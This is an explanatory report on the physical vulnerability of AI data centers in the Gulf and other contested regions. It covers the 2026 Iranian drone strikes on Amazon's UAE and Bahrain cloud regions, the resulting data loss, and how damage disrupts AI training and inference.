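# The physical vulnerability of AI data centers in regions exposed to war

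## What is frontier compute, and why is some of it built in places exposed to war?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialized chips that can train and run the most advanced models. Most of it is in the United States, but some of the largest clusters planned elsewhere are in the Persian Gulf, chiefly in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, within range of Iranian missiles and drones. In March 2026, early in the war that the United States and Israel had launched against Iran, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A month later, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a far bigger cluster near Abu Dhabi, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources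 say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

### What an AI data center contains

The chips, which are the expensive part, sit in racks of servers connected by a fast internal network so that many thousands can work on one problem. A site also needs substations and transformers to bring in power, generators for when the grid fails, and a large cooling plant, because nearly all the electricity the chips draw ends up as heat. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling the cooling, the transformers or the generators. The machines also hold valuable data, above all the model weights. These are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has more or less copied the model.

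Companies describe these sites by electric power because power limits how many chips they can run. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, on a little over 200 megawatts. At that rate, one gigawatt can power somewhat fewer than half a million chips. All the AI chips in the world needed just over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is roughly twice what New York City consumes, so a 5-gigawatt campus would draw about as much power as the city.

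Where AI chips need to be depends partly on whether they are used for training or inference. Training, which builds a model, is one long computation that no user is waiting for, so a company can do it wherever it finds enough power. Inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests, and distance delays the answers. Brookings notes that placing inference near its users improves performance and lowers the cost of moving data. The commercial case for a Gulf site is therefore stronger for inference than for training, which could be done just as well in Texas. How much of the world's compute goes to each is uncertain. The International Energy Agency sees a decisive shift towards inference, while a 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear.

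Customers use many of the clusters catalogued in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) remotely, through cloud services, so a cluster and its users may be in different countries. A Californian company can train a model in Abu Dhabi without moving anyone there, and it can lose the use of that cluster in a war it has no part in.

### The UAE-US AI Campus as first announced

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centers on a 10-square-mile site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. It would be the largest such campus outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the president's brother and national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed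 Al Nahyan, would build it. American companies would operate the data centers, and only they and approved cloud providers could use the chips. The department argued for the location on the grounds that it could serve inference to nearby users, since nearly half of humanity lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE.

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week after the campus announcement, lists the partners as G42, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, the chip designer Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026.

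As its part of a deal with the United States, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) described the commitment as a dollar invested in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on the Abu Dhabi project. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop American technology from leaking to third countries. According to The Straits Times, it also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

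In return, the UAE wanted chips. The Biden administration had limited exports to the Gulf for fear that the hardware would reach China. Under the new deal, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to sources cited in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department gave a figure. At a little over two kilowatts per chip, 500,000 chips would need about a gigawatt of power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* also committed Washington to helping make Emirati investment in the United States more efficient. The two countries were to form a joint working group within 30 days.

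The announcements did not give the exact site. In April 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) still placed it in an industrial zone called KIZAD. But in September, two people told Reuters that Stargate UAE was being built near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete by December. The other 4 gigawatts will probably not go on the same site, since the UAE is reworking the plan.

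### The Saudi plans

Saudi Arabia announced a target of 6.6 gigawatts within a decade during the same presidential tour. The company in charge is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain has signed agreements with many American firms, including Amazon, AMD, Cisco and xAI, and Alexander puts several of these agreements at hundreds of megawatts or more.

Actual construction is much smaller. Humain and a partner have begun the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain was seeking a builder for another 100 megawatts in Riyadh, at about $1 billion. The same month it added 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an American customer it did not name, according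 to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). These three projects total less than 300 megawatts, and some may overlap.

Humain's financing suggests larger plans. In November a state fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain has also picked an infrastructure contractor for a 6-gigawatt campus (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026), though on terms that bring the contractor in early. Most of the Saudi capacity that an enemy could target is still only planned.

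### Why build there at all

People usually give money as the first reason. Alexander estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with undemocratic states, but in 2025 he told his staff that the Middle East held "easily $100B or more" and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. The war has not stopped AI companies from seeking Gulf investment. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a new set of agreements in Abu Dhabi, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

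But Gulf funds also invest in data centers elsewhere. They own some in the United States, and one fund is helping to pay for a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France. Capital is enough to explain why AI companies court Abu Dhabi, but not why they would put chips there. Explaining that requires looking at power, permits and politics.

In late 2024, the newsletter Transformer described the American power problem. One forecast had the world's AI data centers needing 130 more gigawatts by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only 30. This comparison overstates the shortage because it sets world demand against one country's supply. The Gulf has cheap gas and some of the cheapest solar power on record; a Saudi project won a contract in October 2025 at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The heat offsets part of this advantage. A typical data center in the region draws 1.8 units of electricity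 for each unit that reaches the computers, against a world average of 1.54. Five gigawatts is also a lot of power, even for an energy exporter. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

Approval is fast because rulers decide and few residents can object. In the United States, some counties have already halted new data centers, and several state legislatures are considering bans. Yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average time from project approval to running chips at about 22 months in the UAE, before any delay from the war, and only slightly longer, about 24 months, in the United States. The American figure reflects places like Texas much more than California.

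Both governments also had diplomatic reasons to want data centers in the Gulf. Washington wanted the Gulf to build on American technology rather than Chinese. The Gulf states hope that computing will do for them what oil has done. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* describes large-scale compute, alongside energy, as a possible source of new leverage over partners. Abu Dhabi would not gain the same standing by investing in a data center in Ohio.

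### How much is exposed, and where else

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The Gulf's share must be small. At the end of 2024, the region had around 1 gigawatt of data centers installed or under construction, mostly for ordinary cloud services. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE equal less than 2 percent of the power the world's AI chips drew at the beginning of 2026. The full campus would have equalled almost half of that total, though the total is growing quickly. How much AI compute is exposed to war depends mainly on what gets built from now on.

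In this report, a contested region is a place where a hostile state or armed group could plausibly strike fixed sites during the life of the investment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data center lasts twelve years, so one year without an attack is little evidence that a region falls outside this definition. The UAE met it well before 2026. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Iran backs, hit Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022.

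Several other host countries meet it too. South Korea is within range of North Korean artillery and missiles, and no peace treaty has followed the 1953 armistice. It has no major AI cluster publicly known to be running, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects there of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt, together not far short of the Emirati plan. India, which has announced one project of 3 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt, exchanged missile and drone strikes with Pakistan in May 2025. The threat to an Indian site depends heavily on its distance from the border, unlike in the much smaller UAE.

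China claims Taiwan and could strike any point on the island, but the world stands to lose chip factories there more than data centers. Brookings uses Taiwan as an imperfect analogy for what might happen if training clusters, which are slow and costly to replace, became concentrated abroad. Europe 2031 lists no gigawatt-scale project in Taiwan or in Israel, which Iran has repeatedly attacked with missiles. This is weak evidence about either place, because the list covers only some countries and omits smaller sites. The largest project on the list is the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus in the Gulf, where a state has already hit data centers.

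### What analysts warned about before the war

Gulf data centers had many critics before 2026, but their worry was China. The researchers Transformer interviewed in late 2024 feared that foreign spies would more easily steal models trained abroad, that host countries would smuggle chips onward, and that the United States would lose its say over how people used them.

The deals of May 2025 revived the same objections. Senate Democrats complained of a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls. That month, The Cipher Brief interviewed Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They discussed smuggling, Chinese customers hiding behind shell companies, and the host countries' record of surveillance and human rights abuses, but neither mentioned missiles or drones. Adamson had visited a data center in the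 UAE and found its security robust, by which she meant controls such as a ban on Chinese nationals entering the building.

Two months later CNAS published a longer study, *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). By then Iran had fired missiles at the American air base at Al Udeid in Qatar. The study's executive summary favors continued partnership on secure data centers in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. It does not list attack from the air among the dangers. Alexander finished a broadly optimistic first draft on the Gulf's prospects in late February 2026, just before the war began, and then had to add a section on what the war had changed.

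Nothing in the public record shows that physical risk figured in the approval of the deals. The White House and Commerce Department statements mention security several times, but where they explain the term, they mean keeping American technology from being diverted. None of them mentions air defense or says who would protect the site. Officials may have weighed the danger in private, and likely would have with an American air base so close by. If they did, it had no visible effect on the design, which put all 5 gigawatts in one place.

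## What happened to the data centers struck in the Gulf in 2026?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Their opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran retaliated the same day with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American bases, including the UAE and Bahrain. An Amazon data center was on fire by the second day, and Iran also attacked energy sites in those states during the war.

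### The first strikes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage over the internet, reported a disruption in the UAE on Sunday, March 1. It said only that "objects" had fallen on a data center, causing "fire and sparks" and a temporary power shutdown. As w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* pointed out, AWS's next explanation was much clearer, naming drones as the cause. It came almost 36 hours after AWS first reported trouble, according to The Stack.

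Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE. In Bahrain, a drone struck close enough to another facility to damage it. In its status notices, AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, at some of the sites, water damage from firefighting. Amazon declined to answer questions beyond these notices, so they remain the best evidence of the damage.

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power failure in one should leave the rest working. The UAE region has three zones. In early March, AWS described two of them (mec1-az2 and mec1-az3) as "significantly impaired". Many customers had spread their systems over several zones in case one failed, but according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*,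 those plans failed because two zones were lost at once. The next section explains why the zones failed together. In Bahrain, the damage at that point affected one zone.

According to TeleGeography, the main services that went down included EC2, which rents out virtual computers; S3, which stores files; Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand; and two database services. Most applications built on AWS need at least one of these. An unnamed source told Reuters that financial institutions were among the customers affected.

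AWS advised customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported. Some could not, because AWS leaves it to each customer to keep copies outside the region and they had not done so.

### How Bahrain went offline

On March 23, Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its AWS region in Bahrain, the second time in a month that the war had affected the company's operations (Bensinger, *Amazon Says AWS's Bahrain Region Disrupted Following Drone Activity*, 2026). A day later, the AWS status page still showed an update from March 3 (w.media, *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026). An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the disruption to AFP but did not specify the location or any damage (AFP, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). A drone may have hit an AWS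 building or something the building depended on, such as a power line.

The evidence for the attack of Wednesday, April 1, is better. Bahrain's interior ministry said that civil defense teams were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but it did not name the company. A person familiar with the situation told the *Financial Times* that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations, according to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* notes that several regional outlets placed the fire in Hamala, at a site of the telecom company Batelco that also houses AWS equipment. The government thus confirmed the attack, but only the anonymous source and the regional press identified the target.

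*Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (News On AIR, 2026), a report from India's public broadcaster, described the disruption as temporary. But a second Bahraini zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). The April 1 strike is the most likely cause, since the dates fit.

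### What Amazon could not restore

On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS posted an update for each country. In Bahrain, it could not restore data and resources, such as virtual computers and databases, that customers had kept only in that region. The damage had spread over several zones and exceeded what the region's redundancy could withstand. In the UAE, AWS could not restore what customers had kept only in one zone, mec1-az2, but it was still working on the other two zones and on infrastructure that the whole region shares.

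Both updates used the word "exclusively", which was important because customers' losses depended on where else they had stored their data. Companies that had stored copies only in two Bahraini zones lost both, while those that had stored copies only in two UAE zones may still get one back, because at least one copy was outside mec1-az2. Customers with a backup in Europe lost time, and perhaps the most recent changes to their data, but could start again from the backup.

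AWS said that most customers in both regions had already re-established their operations elsewhere, from backups or by copying data that was still accessible, but it gave no figure. The number of organizations that permanently lost data is unknown, and so is how much of that data mattered.

Customers in Bahrain probably saved a good deal of data because about a month passed between the first damage and the complete outage. By late March, Amazon was helping them leave the region. If the first attack had disabled every zone, they would have had no time to copy anything. AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring whatever customers had not moved before the region became unavailable, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

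The AFP report that Geo News carried went further than AWS did, describing the sites as impossible to reactivate, whereas AWS wrote about access to customers' data and resources. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that AWS also said it was replacing the affected infrastructure in the UAE. Either region could reopen with new equipment but without the old data. AWS promised more news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027, and said it remained committed to customers in both countries.

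In March, AWS described only two of the three zones in its UAE region as significantly impaired, but in September it was still restoring resources in all three, including the third zone, mec1-az1. A later strike or damage to the region's shared infrastructure could explain the discrepancy.

All of these were general cloud sites, which ran everyday software for businesses and public bodies. None was built to train frontier models, so the strikes are limited evidence about a site like Stargate UAE. Amazon's customers lost records and working services. The owner of a damaged training cluster could keep copies of its model weights elsewhere and would mainly lose chips and time, but it might lose far more money because the chips are expensive.

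### Why Iran said it attacked

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, claimed responsibility for the March strikes. It said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas. It gave a similar reason for the April strike in Bahrain, describing its targets as data centers that support "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations.

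Iran also presented such attacks as economic retaliation. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that after American and Israeli strikes hit a bank in Tehran, Iran vowed to attack banks, economic centers and technology facilities linked to the United States and Israel across the Middle East. On this reasoning, a data center could become a target even if it did no work for an army. Whether it does such work matters in law, as a later section explains.

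On March 31, the day before the second confirmed attack in Bahrain, the Guards announced that they would target 18 technology companies, which they called "legitimate military targets" in the Middle East. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, named Apple, Nvidia, Tesla, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Intel among them, and described the intended targets as data centers, AI parks and communication nodes. CGTN called all 18 companies American, but MEA Tech Watch's account of the list includes G42, the Emirati company building the UAE-US AI Campus.

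The list included both Tesla and Nvidia, which have no obvious military role in common. It looks more like a selection of famous technology companies than the result of research into which buildings serve American forces. It still had some value as a warning, since a strike on a site housing Amazon equipment appears to have followed within a day.

The video threatening Stargate UAE came out on April 4, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Iran Threatens Stargate AI Data Center Amid Rising Middle East Tensions* (2026). In it, an Iranian military spokesman said that Iran would retaliate against American power and technology infrastructure if the United States attacked Iran's civilian infrastructure. The camera zoomed in on the site from above. According to Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*, a caption claimed that nothing stayed hidden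 from Iran "even if Google conceals it", and the picture then changed to a night-vision view of the data center.

The threat was conditional, and it did not stop construction. But the video showed that Iran knew where the cluster was, which is unsurprising for a building site of that size. If the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, a drone or missile aimed at the base could also hit it by mistake, as could debris from an interception.

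### Claims without confirmation

Iran may also have hit an Oracle site in Dubai. Ynetnews wrote in April that Iran had "reportedly" caused significant damage to Oracle and Amazon facilities. It attributed all of the damage to missiles, however, while AWS attributed its own to drones, so the report is unreliable on details. Oracle is on the Guards' list and is a partner in Stargate UAE, which gives Iran a reason both to attack it and to claim that it had. Without confirmation from Oracle or the Emirati authorities, the Dubai site should not count as a fourth damaged site alongside Amazon's three.

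Reports of American and Israeli strikes on data centers inside Iran are also unconfirmed. The closest well-reported event is the strike on the Tehran bank. Banks usually have their own computer rooms, so a strike on one could easily destroy a data center, but Okaz mentions only the bank. Iran claims to be retaliating, and if its enemies had hit Iranian data centers first, it could say that it was answering in kind. However, the first AWS sites were hit on the second day of the war, before the bank strike that Iran cited as the reason for its wider threats.

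### What is still unknown about the strikes

It is fairly clear that Iran meant to hit the Amazon sites in the UAE. The Guards said so, though an attacker has every reason to claim that a lucky hit was intentional. Tom's Hardware wondered whether these were "lucky" shots that got through the Gulf states' defenses. The UAE had intercepted 2,265 Iranian drones by May 10, so luck could explain how two got through, but it is a much weaker explanation for why both hit data centers belonging to the same company, in zones that AWS had deliberately kept apart.

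The intent behind the first strike in Bahrain is harder to judge. AWS said only that the drone struck "in close proximity" to its facility. The drone may have been aimed at the data center and missed, been aimed at something else, or come down there after air defenses damaged it. The Guards' general claim of responsibility covered the strikes in both countries, so it does not establish what this drone's target was. The evidence of intent is stronger for the attack of April 1, because the Guards had named Amazon as a target the day before and said afterwards that they had been aiming at data centers.

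It is not publicly known whether any of the sites served military users. Amazon could support the American military, as Iran says it does, with or without running any of that work in the Gulf. A cloud region has many customers, and an outsider cannot tell from the building which of them are using it. Iran has not published any evidence that would let others check its claim of a military connection.

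There is no public evidence that the outages hampered American or allied military operations. This is only weak evidence that they did not, because an army that had lost a useful system would have good reason to keep quiet about it, though a well-prepared one would have had copies elsewhere. The known harm fell on commercial customers, and the United States was able to go on fighting.

### Has the war ended?

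A ceasefire began on April 8, and in June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war. Later that month they exchanged missile, drone and air strikes across the Gulf, and each accused the other of breaking the agreement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran, US Trade Blame As Attacks Resume Despite Fragile Truce*. On June 28, an American official said the two countries had agreed to stop the attacks and resume talks on the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf (The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026)).

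Those talks have stalled. In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though ABC News described the fighting as less intense than at the start of the war. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran continued to claim attacks on ships. PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026), published on December 5, described the war as having "no end in sight".

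Bahrain remains exposed to attack. The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) lists one there on November 21 but does not link it to a data center. Any replacement equipment that Amazon installs in Bahrain before a settlement will face the same danger as the original.

Iran's threats against data centers have meanwhile broadened. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, is now secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In October he told Iranian state television that, if attacked again, Iran would target American technology assets across the region, including data centers and AI sites (PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026)). China's *Global Times* reported that fiber-optic cables were also among the possible targets (文远's *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (2026)).

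Rezaei repeated the threat to CNN at the end of November. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said, as quoted in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026). He predicted a crisis worse than the one that followed the 1929 Wall Street crash. In March the Guards had justified their strikes by citing Amazon's work for the American military. Rezaei now spoke of American families' investments, and was referring to data centers still under construction.

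The prediction of an economic crash like that of 1929 is not credible while the Gulf holds so little of the world's AI compute. In *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, Stephen N R (2026) also points out that the United States should have about half of the global data center market in 2030, and that Gulf air defenses have stopped many attacks. A strike could frighten investors well beyond its physical effect, but it would take an enormous panic to cause a crash on that scale.

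The threat to the buildings is more believable, because Iran has already carried out a smaller attack of this kind. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that people should take Rezaei seriously. He thought the warning was also meant to press Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha to talk Washington out of another attack.

Another attack is quite possible. In an interview broadcast on November 19, President Trump said of Iran that "we'll see what happens after January 1", and *The New York Times* reported that he was weighing extensive new strikes. Ten days later he told Axios that Israel should not attack before it had a stable new government. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that by early December he was saying new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

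## How does physical damage stop an AI data center, and how long does it last?

An AI data center can stop working even if all its chips are intact, because the chips also need electricity, cooling, a network, a sound building and staff. Losing any one of these can shut down the site, sometimes within minutes. How long the site stays down depends on what broke and how quickly the owner can replace it.

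### What a site needs in order to run

A data center gets its electricity from the high-voltage grid or from a power plant on the site. Transformers lower the voltage, and other equipment then converts the current in several stages until a chip can use it. Even a reliable server can't run if the converter supplying it has failed. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should judge the reliability of the whole chain, not of each server or battery separately.

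At AWS, backup batteries keep certain functions running through a disruption, and generators can supply the whole facility. The batteries cover the short gap before the generators start, and the generators then run for as long as fuel deliveries continue.

The pumps, fans and chillers that cool a data center run on electricity. If they stop, the halls heat up quickly and the machines shut themselves down to avoid damage, even if the site still has full power.

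A site needs outside links to its users as well as the internal network that joins the chips. If the outside links fail, the machines may keep running, but users can't reach them. The building has to keep out water and dust and be safe enough for people to enter. Staff replace failed parts, arrange fuel and restart equipment. After the war with Iran began, some developers in the Middle East changed their rules on in-person work for safety reasons, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

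The first fire at an Amazon data center in the UAE led to a complete loss of power. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* quotes AWS's notice that the fire department shut off both the power to the facility and its generators while putting out the fire. The generators were there in case the grid failed, but they could not be used while it was unsafe to have any electricity in the building.

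A large site can also disturb the grid that feeds it. Song and colleagues note that the grid's frequency and voltage can swing substantially when big loads suddenly disconnect and return. Some grid operators limit how fast a large customer may change its demand. The operator in Alberta, Canada, allows 10 megawatts a minute, and the Danish operator allows up to 60. At those rates, even an undamaged 1-gigawatt site would need between 17 and 100 minutes to return to full power, though repairs to a damaged site take far longer.

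### Why separate zones can fail together

AWS's *Availability Zones* describes how Amazon designs its availability zones to fail separately. Each zone has its own generators and cooling equipment, and the company designs the zones to draw power from independent substations. Zones can be up to 60 miles (about 100 kilometers) apart. AWS also updates software in different zones at different times, so that a bad update does not break them all.

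AWS's list of shared disasters that this separation should guard against includes failures of the power grid, water supply or fiber connections, as well as earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not war. When AWS describes how it chooses locations, it names flooding, extreme weather and earthquakes as the environmental risks.

AWS cannot put the zones much farther apart because it uses synchronous replication, which makes a customer's program wait until more than one zone has stored the data before a save is confirmed. A signal in optical fiber takes about a millisecond to travel 60 miles and back, which is fast enough for most software. Between continents, each save would take closer to a tenth of a second. Zones this close together are usually in the same country, so a single war can expose them all to attack.

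Virtual computers and their disks sit in one zone, which the customer picks, and AWS's *Zonal services* explains that these services fail independently in each zone. The storage service S3 keeps data across at least three zones by default. According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*, the main types of S3 storage should survive the complete loss of any one zone. AWS designs them for 99.999999999 percent durability over a year, which means losing on average one stored object in 100 billion.

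Odds like these are only possible if disasters strike the zones independently. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of destruction in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. If the only danger is instead a 1 percent chance of a war that destroys all three, each zone is as safe as before, but the chance of losing them all is one in a hundred, 10,000 times higher.

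A faulty generator affects one building, and a flood or fire usually covers a limited area, but an attacker in a war may target several sites because they belong to the same company. Placing sites sixty miles apart does not protect them from a state whose weapons can cross the Gulf. The attacker can also strike again while crews are still repairing the first site.

Bahrain's main island is only about 30 miles long, so the zones there must be much less than 60 miles apart. The region mostly kept working with one zone damaged, which is roughly what AWS had designed for, until it lost a second zone in April.

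AWS has not explained why losing two zones made the whole region's data unrecoverable if a third was still standing. One likely reason is that many databases accept a change only when a majority of their copies agree, which prevents two halves of a broken network from recording conflicting versions. A database with one copy in each of three zones has no majority after losing two. Another likely reason is that storage systems often save space by cutting data into coded pieces instead of keeping full copies, and rebuilding a file might take pieces from any two zones. The third zone may also have been damaged without AWS saying so.

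Capacity is another limit. Data centers in the same zone take over one another's work every day without anyone noticing, but if several are lost, the rest may not have enough capacity, an academic told Fortune (2026). Losing several zones can cause the same problem. When two of the three zones in the UAE were impaired, CRN reported high error rates in S3 and in the database service DynamoDB. About 10 services were disrupted, 20 more were degraded and another 50 were affected to some extent. The disrupted services included the console that customers use to manage their systems, which made it harder for them to move those systems out when they needed to.

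CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that the remedy is a copy outside the region. But many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers in the Gulf must keep their data within national borders, according to TeleGeography. They could not lawfully restore their services abroad and had to wait for the local sites to come back online. These rules protect data from foreign governments and courts, but they also keep every copy within reach of the same attack. TeleGeography thinks governments may eventually have to amend them.

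### How an interruption affects training

Amazon's customers in the Gulf ran many separate programs, most of which could continue if another stopped. Training a frontier model, by contrast, is one program running on tens of thousands of chips. Usually, each chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips combine their results before starting the next step. If one chip stops responding, the others wait, so a fault in a single rack can halt the whole run.

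Such faults are frequent even in peacetime because there are so many chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) includes a test at the failure rate of a cluster with 1.2 million chips, each interrupted on average once a year. That cluster would have an interruption about every 26 seconds. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips, like the one in Abilene, would have one about every five minutes. This is a harsh assumption, but it shows why builders of training systems have to treat interruptions as routine.

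A training run's main protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and whatever else the run needs to resume. After a fault, the system loads the last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since then. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour and is destroyed just before the next save. The run loses 100,000 chip-hours of work, worth $1 million at the $10 per chip-hour that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume. That is a tiny fraction of the price of the chips.

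But if the only copy of the checkpoint is in the same building, a fire could destroy months of training along with the machines. Even with a checkpoint, the company needs another large cluster with fast internal connections to resume training. If it can find only half as many chips, the rest of the run will take about twice as long.

Spreading a training run over several sites would make it less dependent on any one of them, but this has been difficult because the chips exchange so much data at every step. In the DiLoCo method, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and combine their results only occasionally. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares a decoupled version of this method with a standard one that can also continue after losing some chips. The test used a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens (fragments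 of text). The decoupled version produced an equally good model with about one-hundredth of the bandwidth, and it got much more useful work done when hardware failed often.

If a company spread a run evenly over eight sites and permanently lost one, the other seven would need about 14 percent longer to finish the remaining work. A run on a single site would stop if that site were lost. The same paper also reports a test of adding spare chips from other locations to a smaller run, much as a company would want to do after losing a cluster.

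These results are promising, but the model had only 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the tests covered failing hardware rather than the sudden loss of a whole site. The method would also help much less if all eight sites were in the Gulf, where they could fail together as Amazon's zones did.

### Moving inference elsewhere

Inference is easier to move than training. Each running copy of a model needs far fewer chips than a training run and answers requests independently of the other copies. If a company has spare chips in another data center, it can load the same weights there and redirect its users, who may notice only a slightly slower response.

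Whether a company's other sites can take over the work of a lost one depends on how large the lost site was compared with the rest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips are busy 70 percent of the time on average. If a company has ten equal sites running at that level and loses one, the other nine can absorb the work by running at 78 percent. If it has four, the remaining three must run at 93 percent, which leaves almost no spare capacity for the busiest hours. If it has three, the other two would have to run at 105 percent, so some users would lose service.

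Renting capacity from someone else may not solve the problem. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner called Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing and inference capacity is. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, which suggests it sees the same shortage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that providers might have to ration capacity if several governments needed it in the same crisis.

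A large company could probably replace the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE with capacity at other data centers by slowing some services or limiting free users. The full gigawatt would be much harder to replace, because it is nearly a tenth of the world's early-2026 AI capacity and probably no one keeps that much idle.

### How long repairs take

Early estimates of repair times can be badly wrong. A day after the first fire in the UAE, AWS saw "significant signs of recovery" in some systems, although the power was still off. By April 30 it expected restoration in both countries to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In September it was still replacing equipment in the UAE.

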